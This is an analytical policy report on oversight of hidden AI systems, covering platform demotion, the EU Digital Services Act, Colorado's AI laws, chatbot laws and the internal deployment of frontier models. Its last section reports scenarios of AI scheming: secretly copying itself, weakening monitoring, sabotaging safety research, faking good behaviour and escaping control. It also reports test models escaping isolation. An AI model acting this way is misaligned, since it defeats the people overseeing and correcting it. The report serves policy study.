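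The effect on oversight is clearer. In 2022, Gillespie found that the companies' regular reports on moderation left out demotion, although Facebook had published a list of the kinds of content it demotes. An author who suspects demotion has little evidence to judge by, because reach varies so much even without it. On TikTok, an account's most popular video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median one, according to research cited by Narayanan. A post may do badly by chance, and many people who believe that a platform has demoted them are probably wrong.

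Demotion eventually became a political issue, even though it was done quietly. In January 2025 Meta said it would end its US fact-checking programme, which conservatives had long accused of bias, and stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

### Code and data

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan explains why outsiders learned less from this than they might expect. The models learn from users' behaviour, and Twitter could not release them or that data without violating privacy. It also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules, which is the part most relevant to demotion, in case people used it to evade detection.

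The most informative item was the list of weights, which Twitter had to publish separately because it was not in the code. The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. That multiplier alone isn't enough to work out how many more people saw those posts, because reach also depends on how users respond.

The public would learn more from data about what spreads than from code, but outsiders were losing access to that data. Around the time of the code release, Twitter all but ended academic research through its data service, and it had already dismissed its algorithmic transparency team. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram got the most reactions. Journalists had used it to track the spread of false stories and to publish lists of the most popular posts, some of which embarrassed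 the company.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with its Content Library, which holds more data in some respects. But researchers must apply for access, and most news organisations do not qualify, whereas the Washington Post's reporters could watch Trending Topics without permission. Meta has not said that it closed CrowdTangle because of bad publicity, though avoiding more of it would have been a reason to do so.

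### Language models in the feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published the most detail about using language-model technology to rank posts. It released new code on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk had promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*). The 15 May version ranks posts with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots (X, 2026). X adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model released by Musk's company xAI.

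The ranking model takes a user's history and the candidate posts and estimates the probability of 15 actions, from liking a post to blocking its author. The system then computes the usual weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting. The Grok chatbot does not read each post and give an opinion as part of this ranking. A separate set of programs sorts posts into categories and looks for spam and rule-breaking.

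X says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature", the signals engineers had defined by hand, to make the system simpler to run. The change also leaves outsiders fewer readable rules to examine. X's description gives the formula but not the values of the weights, which Twitter had published in 2023. X does now supply a small trained model that anyone can run, though it cannot reproduce a real user's feed.

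Comparing the two releases reveals one change. In 2023, Narayanan was pleased that Twitter did not seem to predict whether people would pause over a post, because rewarding pauses favours trashy material that people stare at but would never share. The 2026 version includes pausing among its 15 actions, but without the weights, nobody outside X can tell how much it counts.

Other companies have similar systems. In *PLUM* (2025), Google engineers reported that a language model adapted to video recommendation found better candidate videos than an existing production system. Better predictions are reason enough to adopt these systems, and neither company presents the change as a response to public hostility.

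### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It explicitly covers demotion and gives outsiders all four powers that make up oversight, though with gaps.

| Power | What the Act requires | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Platforms must tell users why they demoted a post that was illegal or broke their rules, and must describe the main factors in their ranking | A platform can argue that a "borderline" post broke no rule, so that it owes no explanation |
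| To inspect | The largest platforms must assess the risks of their systems every year, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers data | The companies write the assessments themselves |
| To contest | Users can complain to the platform free of charge, then go to an outside dispute body | The outside body's decision is not binding |
| To change | The European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover | Investigations take years |

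The largest platforms must also offer a feed that is not based on a profile of the user. Platforms must send their explanations, without personal data, to a public database. Researchers can now use it to count demotions that companies once left out of their reports.

A Dutch case shows how an individual can use the Act. In October 2023 X restricted the visibility of legal researcher Danny Mekić's account after he shared criticism of a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. X's automated system had mistaken the post for something harmful. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken the Act by not properly explaining the restriction to him. Unlike Mekić, most people whose posts lose reach would neither notice nor go to court, so the law depends heavily on platforms sending the notices without being asked.

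Access to data has improved slowly. The Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024, partly over the planned closure of CrowdTangle, but Meta closed the tool anyway. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That month approved researchers also gained the right to request non-public data, which could include records of how a platform tests its ranking. If this right works well, it would partly answer Meyer's worry, because outsiders could study experiments that a company chose not to publish.

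In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for its misleading blue check marks, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers. The fine did not concern how X ranks or demotes posts.

The European Commission then turned to ranking itself. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to the risks of the recommendation system, including the switch to a model based on Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service.

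## Laws on chatbots and laws on automated decisions

Public objections also reach legislatures, which can make one kind of AI harder to run than another. In May 2026 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed two AI laws 15 days apart. One replaced a 2024 law on *consequential decisions*, which are decisions that strongly affect a person's life, such as those on jobs, housing, credit or insurance, and it requires much less of the companies that automate them. The other set new requirements for chatbots. If legislatures generally act this way, companies will have a legal reason to prefer AI that scores people to AI that talks to them, and the public will have less power over the scoring.

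### The law Colorado never used

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of AI systems, and deployers such as employers and landlords who use them, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This includes unlawful effects on a group as well as unlawful treatment of one person. Deployers had to assess each system at least once a year and again within 90 days of a major change. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, any performance measures and any risk of discrimination. A company that discovered discrimination by its system had 90 days to report it to the state's attorney general.

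The public would have seen only part of this. Each deployer had to list on its website the types of system it used, but it had to share its assessments only if the attorney general asked for them. The assessments were also exempt from the state's open-records law. Under certain conditions, deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip both the assessments and the website list.

Companies never had to comply with any of it. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. On 27 April a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Senators introduced the replacement four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

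The next table compares the 2024 law with its replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, though older anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | None |
| Notice before the decision | Normally sent directly to the person, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
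| Explanation after a refusal | The main reasons, how the AI contributed, and the types and sources of data | The AI's role, within 30 days; the types and sources of data on request |
| Appeal | Human review if "technically feasible" | Human review as far as "commercially reasonable" |
| Public list of systems in use | On the deployer's website | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |

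The new wording makes it easier for companies to refuse human review on appeal. Under the old wording, few companies could have called the review technically impossible, because a person can almost always reread a rental application. Now a company can argue that the review would cost too much.

The replacement is stronger in a few respects. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the computer's output. Ben Green found that other policies on human oversight lacked such a definition. The new law also voids contract terms that let a developer or deployer pass its own liability for discrimination to the other.

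Some groups that might have defended the old law supported the new one. The ACLU of Colorado, which is a civil-liberties group, and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition both testified in favour of it at a committee hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The 2024 law was blocked in court, so they may have preferred a weaker law with a better chance of taking effect. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law's planned start in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

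Only the attorney general can enforce either version. Under the replacement, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### A rejected tenant

Suppose a large landlord in Denver uses a program to score rental applications, and the program rejects 40% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants.

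Under the replacement, each refused applicant receives an explanation of the program's role within 30 days. One asks for more information, finds someone else's debt in the landlord's record on them, and gets the record corrected. The landlord doesn't have to correct the score, because the law excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from the right to correction. Another asks for a human review, and the landlord replies that it gets too many applications for this to be commercially reasonable.

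All 60 explanations can be accurate without revealing that the program refuses black applicants twice as often. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have had to analyse every year whether the program risked this kind of discrimination. The landlord might have done this badly, but the attorney general could have demanded to see the analysis. The replacement law doesn't legalise any discrimination, and a victim can still sue under older laws. But the victim would first have to suspect a pattern that is visible only in the landlord's records.

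The replacement also excludes content moderation, search, advertising and fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision. The 2024 law's exemption for anti-fraud software did not cover software that was a substantial factor in such a decision.

### What Colorado asks of chatbots

The 2024 law covered visible AI too, since it required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The legislature moved that duty into a separate chatbot law and added to it.

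Under Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), anyone who offers a conversational AI service to the public must, from January 2027, estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI and have a procedure for messages about suicide or self-harm. With children, operators may not use points or rewards to encourage more use, and must take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. Operators must also report to the state every year from July 2027, and the state must publish the reports, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). Colorado's replacement law on automated decisions does not require such reports from landlords or employers.

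Still, the chatbot law is not especially strict. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, died in November 2023, opposed the bill as too weak, partly because it required companies to do only what was "technically feasible", the Miami Herald reports. Montoya says a chatbot had sexually groomed her daughter and did nothing when the girl shared suicidal thoughts. The bill also met far more resistance in the legislature than the rollback did, passing the House by 40 votes to 24 and the Senate by 24 to 11.

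### Twelve laws or fourteen

Colorado's choices match a national pattern. State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026, and 14 had become law by July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Eight of the 14 laws came from states with Republican governors and legislatures, and six from states with Democratic ones. Over the same months, Brennen saw a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection", with Colorado as the main example.

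Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, give a lower total two months later because they count differently. Their 12 laws include two from 2025, California's and New York's, which leaves ten from 2026 against Brennen's 14. Brennen includes laws "similar" to companion-chatbot laws, while Tobey and colleagues put laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots in a separate group of at least eight, several of them recent. That separate grouping probably explains most of the difference.

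All 12 laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington's law also requires operators to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, while several other states forbid this only when the user is a child. Connecticut's law prohibits offering a companion bot to a child if the operator could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

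Every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots that serve business purposes or have a narrow function, such as a limited feature in a video game. Most of these laws therefore probably don't cover a customer-service bot like Klarna's, so they hardly affect a company's choice between such a bot and AI that assists human agents.

The laws mainly burden companies that offer companion or general-purpose chatbots. The maker of a companion app can't switch to scoring rental applications to avoid an age-check rule, because that is a different business with different customers. Some companies did cut back on visible AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI banned minors from their chatbots. Meta also uses AI to rank posts, but it was doing so long before anyone objected to its chatbots.

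So the chatbot laws give companies little reason to move AI into the back office. The collapse of the broad laws matters more to the displacement claim, because it leaves people with less power over the back-end AI that companies already use.

### Google and the chatbot bills

Technology companies supported some of the chatbot bills. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but added provisions that favoured the industry. Five exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could have excused companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue, and most narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

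Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused technology lobbyists of supplying legislators with whole bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

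Similar wording in six states suggests that someone coordinated the bills, but it doesn't prove that Google wrote them. Legislators often copy one another, and Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. The bills also kept changing. Hawaii, where Google asked for amendments, ended up with the only law without an exemption for business chatbots.

Google's support doesn't fit well with the idea that lawmakers are punishing visible AI. A company that expects some regulation may welcome a mild law, particularly if it prevents a harsher one. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, feared that the bills would let legislators "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. If the bills are that weak, they would do little to make visible AI more expensive, and companies would have little reason to replace it.

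### Why the broad laws failed

Deaths of children gave chatbot laws an urgency that laws on automated decisions lacked. When Polis signed the Colorado bill, its sponsor Sean Camacho said chatbots had encouraged suicide attempts and engaged in romantic interactions with minors, according to Colorado House Democrats' *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026). Steve Padilla, a California legislator, felt more strongly about the issue after the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him to end his life (Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. The think tank's *The Chatbot Moment* connects the bills with safety risks, the protection of young people and several high-profile incidents.

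An unfair rental score rarely leads to a story like these, because the applicant usually doesn't know it was unfair. This helps explain why legislators hurried to regulate chatbots, but not why Colorado repealed its law on automated decisions.

Industry opposition explains more of that. In an August 2025 special session, Colorado's legislature tried to agree on changes to the 2024 law. Robert Rodriguez, a Senate sponsor of both that law and its eventual replacement, had a compromise with businesses, unions, educators and consumer advocates, but it collapsed even after he withdrew an amendment on liability. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* quotes his explanation: "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Rodriguez was on the losing side, so this is a partisan account, but the final law does limit developers' liability for discrimination to uses that they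 intended, advertised or contracted for.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order said federal efforts to override state laws should spare certain subjects, including child safety and data centres. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards those subjects. By July, states had passed 28 data-centre laws as well as the 14 on chatbots.

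The threat to broadband money offers a rough test of the order's influence. If the threat worked, states with more money at risk should have passed fewer AI laws. By July, states that had passed AI laws had an average of $742 million in such funding, compared with $921 million for states that hadn't, which fits the prediction. But California had not yet passed its expected AI laws. Once it does, the averages become $874 million and $780 million, and the pattern reverses. Because the result depends on one state, it isn't evidence either way. The number of states with new AI laws did fall, from 39 by July 2025 to 29 a year later, though ten of the remaining states were still in session.

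The order also came too late to have started the pattern. In October 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that bills modelled on Colorado's 2024 law had already faltered in states such as Connecticut and Virginia, while legislators had passed five chatbot bills. Some federal pressure preceded the order, because senators had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws earlier that year, but the Senate rejected it.

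None of this evidence connects anger about chatbots with the failure of the broad laws. A connection is possible, for example if legislators had time for only one AI bill and chose the one voters were asking about. But in Colorado, different legislators sponsored the two bills, and the legislature gave final approval to both on the same day. The simpler explanation is that the broad law had powerful opponents and few people knew enough about it to defend it.

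### Europe's uneven timetable

The EU's AI Act covers both chatbots and automated decisions. Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Under the original Act, the chatbot duty and most of the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026.

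In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It did not propose postponing the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. The Commission made the proposal after complaints from industry, but also because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

That reason applies beyond Europe. A chatbot operator can meet a disclosure duty with one sentence on the screen, but a company testing a hiring system for discrimination needs data on its applicants, an agreed measure of fairness and someone competent to run the test. Rules for hidden systems can therefore arrive later and face more opposition, even if the public is no angrier about visible AI than about hidden AI.

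### Claims refused in 1.2 seconds

American legislators still regulate some back-end AI. Brennen counts at least six new state laws in 2026 that restrict how health insurers use AI, in both Republican-led states such as Iowa and Democratic-led ones such as Washington. Several states, including Connecticut and Nebraska, also limited or regulated the use of AI to vary prices. Each of these laws covers one industry and one practice rather than every important decision.

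An example from health insurance shows what such laws have to deal with. In March 2023, the newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American insurer, used a program to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When the two did not match, the program sent the claim to a company doctor, who could refuse it without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

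At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. The company estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, patients would appeal 15,000 of the 300,000 refusals and leave 285,000 unchallenged.

Cigna responded that the program was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that no patient went without care because of it, since it checked claims after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. The company had built the program about a decade earlier to save money, not in response to backlash against visible AI. Patients saw only the refusal, and the public learned about the method from internal documents and former employees.

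A common response is to require a doctor's decision. A 2024 California law requires a licensed health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. That alone would not have stopped refusals like Cigna's, because doctors had approved them. Colorado's new definition of meaningful human review comes closer, because the reviewer must consider the primary evidence, which is impossible without opening the file. But the Colorado law's main duties do not apply to health insurers or other organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. These organisations must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If they use AI to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, they must also explain the AI's role, the types of information it relied on, and how to request a correction or a human review. Neither duty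 requires them to explain why they refused a claim.

Other Colorado rules fill part of this gap. The state has a law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, which the replacement leaves in place. The legislature also passed two laws on AI in health care in 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026). As with credit scoring, people may get more protection from a law written for one industry than from a general law on AI, but only if their problem falls within an industry that has such a law.

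### New York City's missing audits

Colorado now relies heavily on notices, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests how they can fail. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law could cover software such as HireVue's.

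The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*, the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using this tool if it publishes the figure. The employer could still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

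Very few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool. It may have one but let recruiters make the final choice, and decide that the law therefore doesn't apply. Or it may be ignoring the law, and a job applicant couldn't tell from the website which of the three is true.

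The employer also sees how the tool performs before deciding whether the law covers it. If an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.6, the employer can give recruiters slightly more say, conclude that the tool is no longer covered and publish nothing. The published audits may therefore come mostly from employers with good results.

The city's enforcement did little to clear up the uncertainty. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

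Colorado's replacement law covers more systems than New York City's, because a tool counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An employer can't avoid the law just by having recruiters make the final decision. But the employer is still the first to judge whether its tool is covered, and a rejected applicant who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer used no AI or failed to disclose it. Legislators could remove that uncertainty by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses software to score or rank applicants. A former employee, an inspector or a software supplier's customer list could then disprove a false answer.

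## AI used inside the companies that build it

Most laws on chatbots and automated decisions apply once a company offers an AI system to the public or uses it to decide something about a person, but companies often do neither with their most advanced AI for months. *Internal deployment* means using an AI system only within the company that developed it. It matters most for *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because developers usually use them before anyone else can. According to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, and the public still could not use it four months later.

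When AI is used in lending, a borrower who is refused a loan at least sees the refusal, but nobody outside an AI company sees one model helping to build the next. A shift of AI into this role would therefore leave the public with very little to object to.

### Fewer safeguards and wider access

Customers get a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and surrounded with filters and usage limits. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which tries to do whatever they ask, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also connect the model to private code, let it start training runs or have it direct other AI systems. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the same model can therefore pose quite different risks inside the company and outside it.

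Some staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. An employee with that access could tell the model to always serve the employee's own interests, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Companies publish little about who has such access, so it could be the whole staff, one team or a few executives.

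The most consequential internal work is AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". He reported that AI was by then writing about 90% of the company's code. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal.

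### Two scenarios from Apollo Research

Stix and colleagues describe two ways secret internal use could end in disaster. In one, people lose control of the AI. A company gives a system the broad task of improving AI research. The system makes training three times cheaper, so staff give it more computing power and less supervision. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Getting around these obstacles speeds up the research, so the company's own training rewards the evasion. In time the system may secretly copy itself, weaken the monitoring software or sabotage safety research that threatens it. Researchers call this *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend.

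In the other scenario, the AI obeys, and the danger comes from the people who control it. An executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to the newest model and use it to gain economic or political power, perhaps even against an elected government. A traditional coup needs many participants, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan. A capable enough AI could replace most of them. Outsiders might notice a company building huge data centres, but progress from better software has no such visible sign.

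Both stories are hypothetical. When the report appeared, researchers had seen models scheme only in controlled tests, and not very competently. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has since acknowledged that models running with reduced safeguards in its internal tests escaped isolation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not that a model was seeking power.

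Stix and colleagues also estimate how much automation could speed up AI research. They start from a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year. If automated researchers cut it to a ninth every year instead, the company would make a year's progress in six months, because a ninth is a third of a third. That would double the rate of progress, although the report describes it as tripling. Tripling the rate would mean cutting the computing needed to a twenty-seventh every year, and a year's progress would take four months.

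### Laws that mostly watch for a release

Kwon and Casper examined how the main frontier-model laws treated internal use as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are nearly identical in this respect, though the New York law takes effect at the start of 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply.

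One of the three gaps the paper finds is unclear scope. Both American laws define deployment as making a model available to someone else, so the report that a developer must publish before deployment covers only external release. The laws do require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company could measure this by the number of users, the hours of use or how much it relies on the results, and each measure could give a different answer.

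The European rules cover internal use less directly. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but exempts those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption doesn't cover systems used to speed up commercial AI development. One of the Act's explanatory recitals also treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system put into service for the developer's own use. On this reading, the Act would cover most frontier models used for real work inside a company, but nobody has tested that reading in practice.

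The laws also leave a gap because they rely on checks at fixed moments, while an internal model can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on the company's code, connect it to new tools and let it direct other models. Each change may look minor, and the company decides which changes are big enough to report. The next table applies the rates from Apollo's calculation to the time between checks.

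| Time | What happens at that interval | Efficiency gain at 3 times a year | Efficiency gain at 9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Summaries of internal risks under the two American laws | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | Mythos in internal use, with no public release | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | Developers' yearly reviews of their own safety frameworks | 3 times | 9 times |

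These factors measure efficiency, not danger, and progress may not be this smooth. They still show why a reporting interval that seems short today could become long if AI speeds up research.

Regulators also lack information about internal AI systems, because these draw no public complaints or news stories. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, data and models, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only to systems released outside the company, so a developer could break the law for years without anyone noticing.

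| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU law and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Yes, with "extensive" use undefined | The same, for models with a link to New York State | Probably, but untested |
| When the company must report or reassess | Every quarter, plus changes it considers substantial | The same | When it judges that a model's capabilities have changed materially |
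| What regulators receive | Confidential summaries, and reports of safety incidents within 15 days | Confidential summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None | Not part of the comparison |

Neither American law lets regulators verify the summaries independently, whereas bank supervisors can examine a bank's scoring models and American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. The European code requires a much more detailed report once a model is on the market. Kwon and Casper write that regulators would not get this report for a purely internal model. That fits poorly with their own reading of the Act, under which building a model into an internal system already puts it on the market.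 If European regulators adopted that reading, they would have a good argument for demanding the detailed report for such models.

### The argument against delaying release

People who worry about AI often want companies to test a finished model and hold it back until it passes. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this can make things worse:

1. A company finishes a model that can do AI research and uses it internally before releasing it.
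2. That model helps to build a stronger successor. If its goals are bad, or if it serves only a few people, the successor is likely to inherit the fault.
3. The company eventually releases a successor that is capable of taking power, and the disaster happens then.
4. A safety test just before that release comes too late. The successor may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it or escape. Competitors and eager customers also press for release, and thieves may steal the model.
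5. Delaying earlier releases doesn't interrupt this sequence. It only leaves the public further behind what the company has.

The post therefore advises against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For example, if a company finishes a new model every four months and releases each one immediately, the public and the staff use the same model. If it delays each release by four months while the staff use the new model, the public is always one model behind. If the staff also wait four months, the gap disappears, and the next model arrives later because they couldn't use the new one to help build it.

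A wide gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases is harmful even if no AI ever tries to take over. Fewer people can see what the technology does, so society has less time to react. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models, and the strongest ones give a small group an advantage. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario by the same group, only the leading company and a few officials see AI research accelerate, while the public uses models that are months old. Sharing a model with selected partners helps a little but, according to the post, misses most of the benefits of a public release.

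It is unclear how much the public learns from a model's release. Concern about AI jumped in Pew's surveys just after ChatGPT appeared and has hardly risen since, even though far stronger models have been released. The public seems to have learned more from a spectacular first release than from later improvements.

The post takes two objections seriously. The more obvious one is that a public model could help criminals carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The post accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term, but finds the effect over one to five years unclear, since wide release also lets more defenders use the model and shows everyone what the risks are. Biological weapons may be the harder case because attackers have more of an advantage there, although a developer can block dangerous biology questions without hurting many defenders. The post argues that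 Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and should have come out soon after training.

The other objection is that rivals can use a released model for their own research or train their models on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. According to the post, this is plausibly the biggest downside of release, but the benefits probably outweigh it. A developer can also try to block the use of its model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

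The post acknowledges that these are guesses and that delaying releases could be a useful first step towards delaying development. The argument is most convincing for a model that already does much of a company's research, because holding back a weaker one widens a gap that matters less.

### What held models back in 2026

Companies or the US government delayed several frontier models in 2026. Anthropic chose to release Mythos only to selected partners at first. The government held back Claude Fable through export controls. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

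In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

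The companies' explanations mention security, misuse and alignment, not public opinion. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the risks had become clearer because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

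As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models. Export controls are normally a tool of national security and foreign policy, but public hostility may have made politicians more willing to intervene, and nothing published so far rules that out.

The pattern of the delays supports the security explanation, although companies also have a motive to give a responsible-sounding reason. If public dislike had caused the delays, companies would have cut back the products that people complain about, such as synthetic actors in advertisements and companion chatbots. They held back their most technically capable models and kept selling older chatbots. Some of the organised pressure for a slowdown also came from inside the industry. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asking the US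 government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Some internal work was interrupted during this period, contrary to what the displacement claim would predict. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the AI Futures Project's post, the export controls on Fable may have interrupted Anthropic's internal use as well.

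In November, Anthropic paused general releases, which widens the gap between the models its staff can use and those the public can use. But it also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei denying that any incident prompted the delay and calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

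As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This delay is much shorter than the public's wait of more than four months for Mythos, but it applies to the internal use that worries the AI Futures Project.

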